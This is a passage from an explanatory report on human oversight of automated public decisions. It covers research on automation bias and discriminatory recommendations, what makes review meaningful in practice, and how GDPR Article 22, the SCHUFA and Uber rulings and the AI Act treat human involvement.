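The experiment also had no right answers, because the three offenders were imaginary. A place that fits police intuition might be the wrong one. The officers' reluctance to follow unwelcome advice may therefore mean that they would catch the system's mistakes, or that they would reject its advice when it had detected something they had missed. In the formula, this reluctance could raise *h* or *f*.

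### Recommendations that favour men

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether reviewers correct a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The Centre published a longer report on it, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025.

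The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, which stood in for work. They also received a small loan that tripled in value, and chose how much of it to give back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models left them out. Both generic models favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

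A total of 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third had a fair model, and a third had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that it included gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

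The warning made no visible difference. According to a conference summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one, taking the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased. With only two applicants to choose from, someone tossing a coin would agree with the model about half the time. The participants were therefore paying little attention to either model, and the result is poor evidence of automation bias.

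This helps explain two quite different accounts of the same experiment. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit within the Centre that ran it, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that overseers were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not its designers had programmed it for fairness. Both descriptions fit a figure of 55%, but read alone, they suggest opposite problems.

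The fair model reduced gender bias in participants' choices but not nationality bias, and the researchers report that the generic models shifted choices toward the groups those models favored. Before seeing any advice, just over half of the participants preferred male applicants, and Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Their choices reflected these preferences about as much with an AI as without one. Selective adherence should have made the preferences affect choices more when participants had an AI, so this result is in tension with the Dutch experiments and with the researchers' own observation that people overrode the fair model to suit their prejudices.

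A discriminatory recommendation can also be accurate. The generic lending model classified 91.7% of applicants correctly and the fair one 84.5%, and the gap in hiring was nearly the same. Both percentages may be too high because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on. A participant who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow the model that discriminated. If an agency counts only wrong predictions as errors, a reviewer who corrects discrimination will appear to make the results worse.

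In later interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A recruiter who sees that the tool marks women down can override it for the candidate she is reviewing, and the experiment allowed this. To protect the women other recruiters review, she would have to refuse to use the tool or persuade her employer to stop using it, and the experiment offered neither option.

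These reviewers were bankers and recruiters, not public officials. A recruiter may choose freely among qualified applicants and benefits from picking a productive one, whereas an official at the housing agency must apply the same income limit to everyone and gains nothing from which tenant gets the allowance. The official has less room for personal preferences but can still decide whose letter to read carefully.

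### Overrides that help and overrides that hurt

Since 2011, Kentucky law has required judges to consult a risk score when they decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a thesis on when people accept the authority of digital systems, cites the legal scholar Megan Stevenson's finding that if judges had followed the tool, 90% of defendants would have gone home without paying bail. In practice, fewer than a third did. After a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law.

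The economist Alex Albright found that the judges were more likely to depart from the tool's default recommendation, and to set harsher conditions, for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Stevenson suggests that some judges did not think the score gave them any new information. In a survey that Weggemans cites, judges generally considered their own judgement more accurate than a risk assessment.

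A high override rate can reflect good judgement if judges have useful information that the tool lacks. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed a way to estimate this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), a study of bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

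Random overriding increases errors when the software is usually right. An official who overrides 3% of all outputs at random has an *h* and an *f* of 3%. If the software makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, she corrects 15 of them and adds 285, so the total rises to 770. The judges whose overrides helped were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. For instance, a judge might be too strict with the next few defendants after someone she recently released commits a violent crime.

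Bail judges have an independence that benefits officials lack, and they have to predict future behaviour, which no document can settle. Pell's income, by contrast, can be looked up. An official who checks the payroll record could be right in nearly all of her overrides, even if she would be no better than most of the judges at predicting who will abscond.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found a more encouraging result among staff who answer a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County and use the screening tool's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information, including what the caller had told them. This is evidence that public employees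 can sometimes tell good advice from bad without anyone pointing out the error.

Officials may also notice a wrong output but leave it alone to save the override for a more serious case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this choice mathematically. In their example, a caseworker assigns homeless families to emergency shelter or to scarce transitional housing. A default rule recommends one of the two, and the caseworker can depart from it only a limited number of times. The best strategy is to override when the gain for the family is larger than the expected value of keeping the override for later.

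Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two cases to go. In half of all cases the default is the best choice, and in the other half an override brings an average gain of ten points on some scale of welfare. Saving the override for the last case is worth an average of 0.5 × 10, or five points, so she should use it on the first case only if the gain is more than five. If the family in the first case would gain four, she leaves the default in place even though she knows an override would be better for them.

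Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the scale of the gains does not affect how often the reviewer overrides. If every gain doubles, so does the value of waiting, and she makes the same choices. Her choices do depend on how the gains are distributed. When most are modest but a few are enormous, she should save her overrides for those few, and when they are all fairly similar, she should use her overrides early.

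Records from homelessness services in St. Louis show some of this pattern. Caseworkers more often departed from the usual rule to assign a type of housing when places in it had recently become free. Their overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers had to reconstruct the usual rule from past decisions, so the caseworkers were not overriding a machine. Still, the model shows why *h*, which measures the errors officials correct, may understate the errors they notice.

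### Why the findings differ

Psychologists discovered automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did simulated flight tasks with or without a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid missed events that the others caught, and followed its wrong instructions even when their instruments contradicted it. Selten and colleagues note that the bias mainly occurs in fields where people have long used very reliable systems. A police officer who sees three recommendations from an unfamiliar program in an online survey has no time to become complacent. An official who has approved 5,000 correct outputs might react differently to the next one, but the Dutch experiments cannot show how.

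The participants also differed in how much they knew or believed beforehand. Police officers have opinions about escape routes and judges have opinions about defendants, but a reviewer who sees that Pell's income is 2,070 euros probably has no prior opinion for the software to contradict. Selective adherence seems more likely in decisions that call for judgement about people, and automation bias in decisions about figures and records that officials have no other reason to doubt. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of decision directly, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also suggests that the type of task and the level of automation influence which bias is stronger. It adds that time pressure and complex tasks can increase overreliance, while having to answer to others can reduce it.

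The findings also depend on how researchers define following the advice. The Dutch study of teachers compared an algorithm with a human expert, the police study measured trust, and the Joint Research Centre compared a fair model with a biased one. Officials who behaved the same way throughout could show no automation bias in the first study, high trust in the second and indifference to the model's bias in the third. The inquiries into Robodebt and the other scandals do not establish how far officials defer to a machine either, because officials there often worked under instructions that discouraged or prevented corrections.

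Language models may produce a form of overreliance that simpler recommendations do not, because they present a wrong answer together with a fluent argument for it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this with management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). One task, chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, required combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. The participants worked in the private sector, and the model is now several generations old. A current model would probably solve that task, but officials who meet fewer errors might be even less prepared for the ones that remain.

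### What explanations add

Explanations are a popular remedy, because an official who knows why the software recommended a rejection should find it easier to spot a bad reason. In the police experiment, however, explanations had no significant effect on trust, whether or not the advice matched police intuition. Half of the possible versions of each case included one. After the cash machine robbery, for example, the explanation was that the system had chosen the place near the motorway because robbers often flee that way. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

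*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text explanations, image explanations and a combination of both with retired police officers and lay people using a predictive policing system. The combination made the retired officers trust the system more, but their decisions did not improve. None of the versions helped people judge when the system deserved their trust.

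In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could see the discrimination on the screen. The generic model displayed two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female", and participants still followed it as often as they followed the fair model. Every participant who worked with an AI saw explanations of this kind, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without the explanations.

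More trust is a poor goal in any case. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, aim instead for *appropriate reliance*, which avoids both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance. An explanation that makes every recommendation look more convincing will reduce both kinds of override. In the earlier example, suppose *h* falls from 40% to 30% and *f* from 3% to 2%. Total errors fall from 585 to 540, but 350 of the software's mistakes now get through, up from 300, and the people affected include those like Pell whom the review was supposed to help.

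Explanations probably help most when they point to something an official can check, such as the date of the last wage from Pell's evening job. The police system's sentence about motorways was a general claim that officers could judge only by what they already believed, which may be why it had so little effect.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An agency could also hide the recommendation until the official has recorded her own decision. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with others such as making people wait for the advice or ask for it. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced but did not eliminate overreliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited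 more than others. The tasks concerned the nutritional content of meals and the participants were not officials, so the size of the effect in a benefits office is unknown.

Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation works only if the official has the evidence in a form the software has not already processed. If Pell's official saw only the total of 2,070 euros, she would reject the claim on her own, then feel more certain when the software's recommendation matched. Likewise, an asylum official would have to read the transcript before the language model's summary.

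The method may also replace one distortion with another. People who have committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, and the police experiment suggests that they would then trust the software when it agreed with them and doubt it when it did not. Officials might correct more of the software's mistakes but also reject more of its good advice, raising both *h* and *f*. An agency could limit this by sending every disagreement to a second official, who would examine the original documents without knowing which answer came from the software. If the first official is wrong in 10% of cases and the software in 5%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 14% of cases, or 1,400 out of 10,000. The 50 cases in which both were wrong would go unnoticed.

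## What a reviewer needs in order to change the outcome

An official who decides Joan Pell's claim before seeing the software's recommendation may notice that the software is wrong. That helps Pell only if the official can then change the outcome. Most writers on the subject agree that human involvement should be "meaningful" but disagree about what makes it meaningful.

### Four accounts of "meaningful"

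The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper about machines such as weapons and self-driving cars. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the *tracing* condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that others might hold them responsible for it.

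Pell's rejection fails the tracking condition. The law is meant to help tenants on low incomes, but the software responds to whether an employer has closed a payroll record. An official can make the process respond to income again by opening the record and correcting the figure, but not by only signing the decision. The rejection may also fail the tracing condition, if the designer didn't know how often employers leave records open and the official didn't know that the register overrides the claimant's own figure.

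*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) describes four things a reviewer needs. The first two are *causal power* over the system and its effects, and *access to knowledge* about the situation. The third is *self-control*, the ability to decide what to do and carry it through, which fatigue can weaken. The fourth is *fitting intentions*, such as wanting to protect the people concerned.

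The EDPS's 2025 report builds on this list but replaces Sterz and colleagues' self-control with agency, meaning that the reviewer must be able to override the system when appropriate. An official with full permission to override can still be too tired to use it well in her tenth hour of reviews.

The EDPS also defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This definition fits a whole office better than a single case. An official who checks the payroll record of Pell's neighbour and confirms a correct rejection has done her job properly without improving the decision.

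The Dutch data protection authority instead gives organisations questions to ask about their own procedures. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the finished guidance on 24 July, after a public consultation. The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), states that it is not a checklist and that not every question suits every process.

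The regulator also expects organisations to show that human involvement is real. It urged the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority that had run the childcare benefits system, to produce a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its automated selection tools. According to the Belastingdienst, one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human involvement did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it.

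Together, these accounts suggest that a reviewer needs independence as well as authority, information, competence and time. An agency might provide none of these even if it promises all five in its handbook.

### Authority: Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff interviewed each person and entered the answers. Niklas notes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. According to GISWatch, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8 and calculated a profile from the total.

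About a third of people received profile III, which excluded them from most programmes that help people into work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that they could not appeal against the profile. An official's power to change it therefore mattered a great deal.

Officials could change the profiles that the software assigned, but they seldom did. Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that officials changed fewer than one profile in 100. This figure alone does not prove that they were rubber-stamping, because the software might have been right almost every time. But if 5% of the profiles were wrong, officials would have corrected fewer than one error in five, even assuming every change was right. The figure also does not count cases where an official got the profile she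 wanted by choosing a different answer in the interview.

The reasons staff gave are better evidence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that staff learned from a handbook that the system would record every change, and that fear of punishment kept them from making many. It cites *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), in which an adviser recalled a trainer's warning not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and staff would "have to explain themselves". The trainer had helped to design the tool. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

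*How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same job centres, argues that earlier research concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies four kinds of influence: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The lack of an appeal is a policy influence, a manager's ban on changes is organisational, and a log of every change is technological. The study can't show how common such pressures are elsewhere, but these pressures explain why a course on automation bias would have done little for an adviser whose manager had forbidden changes.

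An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers have real authority could follow up a sample of overrides. It should find out whether a manager reversed them, and what happened to the officials who made them. If there are too few overrides to sample, it could ask officials about the last time they disagreed with the software but accepted its result anyway.

Even an adviser who felt free to change any profile could not have changed the rule that excluded people in profile III from most programmes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that the government decided to abandon the system after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm in 2020 that lowered about 40% of students' grades below their teachers' predictions. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group similarly had no power to change how the regulator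 used the algorithm.

### Information: checking a record against itself

A Dutch municipality uses a program called Avola to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that developers translated from the law, and the caseworker makes the final decision. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues held interviews and workshops about the system with eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups, and used their answers to work out how it could fail.

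In one hypothetical case, a check against government registers fails because the data are out of date. The caseworker accepts Avola's recommendation, perhaps because she thinks the program simply applies the law, and an eligible person gets no benefit. De Troya and colleagues attribute her mistake to over-reliance. But a more sceptical caseworker would do no better if she, like Pell's reviewer, saw only the entry the software had used.

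A reviewer needs evidence that the software did not have. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks organisations whether their reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. In its example, software may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. A reviewer who is allowed to contact the person can clear this up, although the regulator warns that asking for more information can itself be a burden.

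Adding 50 more fields to the reviewer's screen does not meet this condition if they all come from the register that gave the software wrong data, because the reviewer still can't see the error. An agency can better judge whether it meets the condition by checking how often reviewers consult something the software has not processed, such as a letter, an original payslip or the claimant. If they did so in none of 200 sampled cases, they had no independent check on the software's inputs.

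The municipality has little idea how often such errors happen. In its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, it answered a question about which error measures it used by saying that errors occur but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues think this reflects a lack of expertise or resources. A reviewer who does not know whether the program is wrong in one case in 50 or one in 5,000 cannot judge how much evidence she needs before overriding it.

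### Competence: knowing the law and the tool

Pell's reviewer has to understand both housing law and the software. To check legal knowledge, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. To check their understanding of the software, it suggests asking them which inputs matter most, how changing one input would affect the result, and how often the algorithm makes mistakes. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, it recommends a team that combines them.

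A training certificate is easy to obtain and is weak evidence that an official can recognise a wrong recommendation. A course may teach officials how to operate the system without showing them any of its errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which experiencing such failures during training reduced automation bias.

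A reviewer needs more than professional expertise. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. An official with 20 years in housing benefits may be misled in the same way.

Automation can also erode the skill it relies on. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. An official who has approved the software's calculations for five years may have forgotten how to calculate an allowance herself. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to assess without the algorithm. If a specialist then checks their answers,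 the agency will learn whether they could have corrected the software.

### Time: 67.5 seconds a case

Suppose an agency gives an official 400 cases in a 7.5-hour day. If she never takes a break, she has 67.5 seconds for each case. If reading the screen takes 20 seconds and recording a decision takes 10, she has 37.5 seconds left to check anything. Opening the payroll record takes two minutes and a telephone call takes ten, so in a typical case she can do neither.

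She could spend five minutes on each of 55 cases and 30 seconds on each of the other 345. If 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong and she chooses the 55 at random, she will closely examine about three of the wrong ones on average. If the software instead flags claims where declared and registered income disagree, and 12 of the 20 errors are among the 55, she will closely examine about four times as many errors in the same day. The agency would need between four and five officials to give every case five minutes.

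Disagreeing with the software may take longer than agreeing with it. At the municipality that uses Avola, quality staff check whether caseworkers had good reason to depart from the program's recommendation. One participant in the workshops held by de Troya and colleagues noted that the public description of Avola could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, which might include time pressure and having to justify any disagreement in writing. If a justification takes ten minutes, the official with 400 cases loses the time for almost nine others with each override. An agency could reduce this pressure by also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals, and by setting lower targets on days with many overrides.

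The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process with reviewers to see how long they take. Reviewers can't use the ten minutes per case that a handbook allows if their daily target requires them to finish one a minute. The software's logs are better evidence than the handbook, but mostly of bad reviews. An approval five seconds after a 12-page file was opened shows that nobody read it, but if the file was open for ten minutes, the official may still have been away from their desk.

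### Independence: who gains from a refusal

A reviewer can have all of this and still have a reason not to change the outcome. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a hypothetical intermediary that settles insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers can still find errors, but the instruction discourages them from making corrections that would cost the insurer money.

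Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, has created a related incentive through WISeR, a programme that began in six states on 1 January 2026. Under WISeR, contractors use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. The Contrarian objects that the contractors earn their money from the savings their denials produce. When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, announced WISeR in June 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request, and that it would adjust the contractors' pay according to measures of quality.

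Suppose a contractor receives 15% of the savings. It earns $1,800 if its clinician refuses a $12,000 procedure and nothing if she approves it. Her salary may not depend on her answer, but the contractor chooses its reviewers and sets their workload. Refusing a useless procedure also benefits the patient and the taxpayer, but in a borderline case the payment gives the contractor a reason to prefer a refusal. A flat fee for each review would remove this incentive, though it would reward contractors for working fast.

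Medicare could test whether clinicians are independent by sending a sample of approved and refused requests to other clinicians whose employer gains nothing either way, without telling them what the AI or the first clinician decided. The share of requests refused would not show this, because the programme targets treatments that Medicare suspects doctors of overusing. Successful appeals would be more informative, but they leave out patients who give up. The Contrarian's article is an opinion piece and gives no results of this kind.

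Reviewers in public offices can lack independence even when no money is involved. In the Avola municipality, a complaint about a decision goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have to judge her own work. The EDPS describes several alternatives, including two reviewers who decide without seeing each other's answers, and limited terms for people in supervisory roles. The legal scholar Johann Laux calls this approach "institutionalised distrust" because it assumes that reviewers may be biased or have interests of their own. The EDPS warns that it may fail when the whole organisation shares the bias.

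### If the machine is more accurate

The five conditions are meant to help reviewers improve decisions. If software made fewer mistakes than any official could, improving decisions would no longer be a reason to keep the official. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that some decisions would still need a person. When a judge sends someone to prison, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, somebody must take responsibility for that judgement, knowing what it means for the person affected.

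Susienka calls this *bearing the moral weight*. She thinks people are owed it as a form of "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect everyone deserves simply as a person. In her view, software cannot provide this respect because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. An official who merely passes on the software's answer doesn't provide it either.

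The main reply is that wrong decisions also fail people. If officials wrongly refuse treatment to 5% of 10,000 patients and software would wrongly refuse it to 2%, insisting on officials means 300 more wrongful refusals. Those patients might reasonably care more about getting the treatment than about having an official who feels the weight of refusing it. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, for instance when the alternative is delay, and that someone who has experienced bias may prefer AI. She wants the public to decide which decisions require a person, and suggests that these probably concern liberty, health and relationships. It is unclear whether the decision about Pell's housing allowance would be one of them.

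She also objects that a statistical prediction treats a person as a member of a group instead of as an individual. But officials generalise too, like the one who suspects that cleaners hide second jobs. And a judge could examine an accurate prediction, find it convincing and base her own decision on it. Susienka doubts that having a human approve the output is enough, because reviewers face psychological and organisational pressure to conform.

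Her argument is more persuasive about refusal than about correcting errors. Drawing on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, she argues that people who apply a law to particular cases must repeatedly consider whether it is a good law. Software could suspend the allowances of 3,000 tenants exactly as the ten-day rule requires without any official having to consider whether the rule is good.

### Blame without control

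Requiring a person to take responsibility can also be unfair to that person, who may be blamed for a system they could not control. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice interfered with the speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, so the pilots had to fly manually in conditions they had too little training for. They made serious mistakes, but an investigation that looked only at those mistakes would have left the training and cockpit design unchanged.

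A reviewer in a benefits office can be at risk whichever way she decides. If she has to justify overrides but not approvals, as the Polish trainer's warning implied, approving is the safest choice day to day. But if the approvals turn out to be wrong, her name is on them, and the agency can point to the handbook that allowed her to override. The EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the procedures let the error through before asking why the reviewer did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that reviewers should not be punished for mistakes they make when overriding the algorithm, although the organisation must still check the quality of their work.

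A reviewer who is well equipped to correct errors can still be responsible for something she cannot prevent. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cautions that detailed questions about human involvement may distract an organisation from the possibility that the decision itself is unethical. The official with the list of 3,000 tenants may have all the information, competence and time she needs. But if the procedure lets her correct individual entries and not stop the release, her signature makes her answerable for a programme she cannot refuse.

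## What the law counts as human involvement

The official who signs the list of 3,000 names may be answerable for it, but her signature can also change the tenants' legal position. In some countries, people have stronger rights against a decision made by software alone than against one that a person helped to make. An agency may therefore benefit from adding an official to the process, even if she doesn't consider the cases.

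### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests.

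Public authorities mostly depend on the exception for decisions authorised by law, because a benefit such as a housing allowance is not a contract and someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. In practice, Article 22 lets agencies automate decisions only after a law authorises it. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows fully automatic decisions only where legislation permits them and leaves the agency no discretion. This protects people whose cases call for judgement, but it also gives a government that wants to automate a reason to remove discretion from the law.

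Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. The rejection of Joan Pell's claim would be solely automated if her agency's software rejected it and printed the letter, but not if an official checked the payroll record first. But the official in her case approved the rejection without reading it, and the text of the Article does not specify whether such a decision is solely automated.

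According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), guidelines from the European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a symbolic act and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority tries to turn this standard into questions that organisations can use to check their own practice. By this standard, the software alone rejected Pell's claim, even though the agency's records show an official's approval.

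### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which one organisation calculated a score and another used it to decide. The judgment is usually called the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics, and passes the score to banks and other businesses.

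A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It said its customers made the actual decisions. If that was right, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

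The court identified three conditions, all of which must hold for Article 22 to apply.

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, but Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects. The regulation's preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the term was broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
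2. *The decision must be based solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's software produced the score, and nobody disputed that this was automated profiling. Because the court was treating the score itself as the decision, it didn't matter here that a person at the bank might act later.
3. *The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, and that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, at the very least.

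The court also considered what would happen if it treated the score as only preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made a decision. The bank might have to explain its decision, but generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, so neither would explain the score to the applicant. Organisations could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

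A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that the ruling's reasoning depends heavily on the German court's description of how banks behave. The ruling does not specify how strongly a score must influence the decision. A score that leads to refusal in almost every case is enough, but one that does so in 60% of cases might not be.

Agreement rates alone cannot settle this, since officials may agree with software because it is right. The Polish unemployment profiles would probably have met the court's test because they largely determined what help a person could get. The Dutch childcare benefits model is a less clear case, as a high score only sent an application to a reviewer. The score might still count as a decision if payments stopped during the review, but probably not if the parent was unaffected until the review ended.

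The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an agency must comply even if nobody complains. The Article lists the right to human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent, but the court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide it too. Such a law must also let people state their view and challenge the decision, and require the agency to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Pell would therefore be entitled to have a human look at her case, but only if she asked after the software had rejected her claim.

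### Two signatures in Kraków

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts. Uber argued that people reviewed its automated fraud checks. It said that its software only raised the first suspicion. Employees in a specialised team then investigated, following instructions to look beyond the software's information, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

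On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the drivers. It held that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Fountain Court Chambers quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures showing that the review team in Kraków had spoken to drivers before deciding. The fourth driver lost the claim because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible enough.

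The appeal court's approach is better for citizens because it asked what reviewers had done in these cases, not just what the protocol told them to do. But an interview is only a rough sign of real review. An employee who studied a driver's journeys for an hour without contacting anyone might appear to have reviewed the case less carefully than one who spent five minutes reading out a script. An agency could respond by recording more telephone calls without letting any of them change the result.

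The fourth driver also lost the right to an explanation. Metikoš notes that the court limited this right to solely automated decisions, whereas Austria's data protection authority had granted it in 2020 in a case where a person was involved. He prefers the Austrian view because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. Under the Dutch reading, an agency that adds a genuine reviewer may owe people less information about its software, even though they may need it to show the reviewer what went wrong.

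When no human is involved in a decision, a regulator can impose a penalty much more severe than a court order to hand over information. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly 825 million euros for other account closures and suspensions between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions involved no human at all. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber disputes this, plans to appeal and says it never automated permanent closures.

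The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover. A government agency has no comparable turnover, and the same regulator's fine in the childcare benefits scandal was far smaller.

### Plans to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. If Article 22 became only an individual right, an agency might be free to automate decisions about everyone who did not object.

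National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved away from the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of their first compromise had dropped the change. In April 2026, an explanatory note for the second compromise, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), said the text preserved the prohibition. But the text made the contract exception easier to use, because a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help banks and insurers more than benefits agencies, which rely on legislation.

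The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains. The current Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

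### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies whether or not a decision was solely automated. Its main duties concern AI systems it calls "high-risk", including those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits and those that help officials examine asylum applications. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it, such as Pell's agency.

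Article 14 tells providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to:

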